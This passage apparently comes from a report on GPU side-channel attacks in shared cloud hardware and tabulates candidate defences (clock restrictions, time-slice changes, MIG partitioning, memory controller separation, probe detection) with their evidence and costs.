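No major cloud provider appears to have responded publicly to the 2026 attacks.

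### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Channel addressed | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted or coarser clocks | Any attack that uses the affected clock | Untested; spies can use other clocks or none | Harder to time legitimate GPU code |
| Equal fixed slices | Length of the victim's turns | Untested | Idle GPU time |
| Changing the slice limit | Length of the victim's turns | Untested | More switching or longer waits |
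| Limit on each tenant's share | Differences in GPU use | Untested | Slower demanding workloads |
| Random delays | Texture and copy timings | Untested | Slower legitimate programs |
| MIG | Time slices and most on-chip contention | Blocked a time-slice probe on an A100; leaks kernel launches on Hopper | Fixed partitions with less memory |
| Whole GPU per tenant | All sharing within the chip | Follows from the hardware; links and main memory can still leak | Idle hardware |
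| Separate memory controllers | Main memory | Song and colleagues measured a drop in delay from 336 to 0.3 ns | Fewer placement options; effect on speed unmeasured |
| Footprint flattening | Size of the memory region in use | Song and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 96% to 47% | Constant extra memory traffic |
| Added memory barriers | Kernel launches across MIG instances | Untested, but similar noise halved a covert channel's capacity | An extra instance or slower memory access |
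| Fewer, longer kernels | Kernel launches and possibly time slices | Untested | Extensive reprogramming |
| Detecting the probe | Attacks with repeated launches or a visible slowdown | Untested | Monitoring and false alarms |
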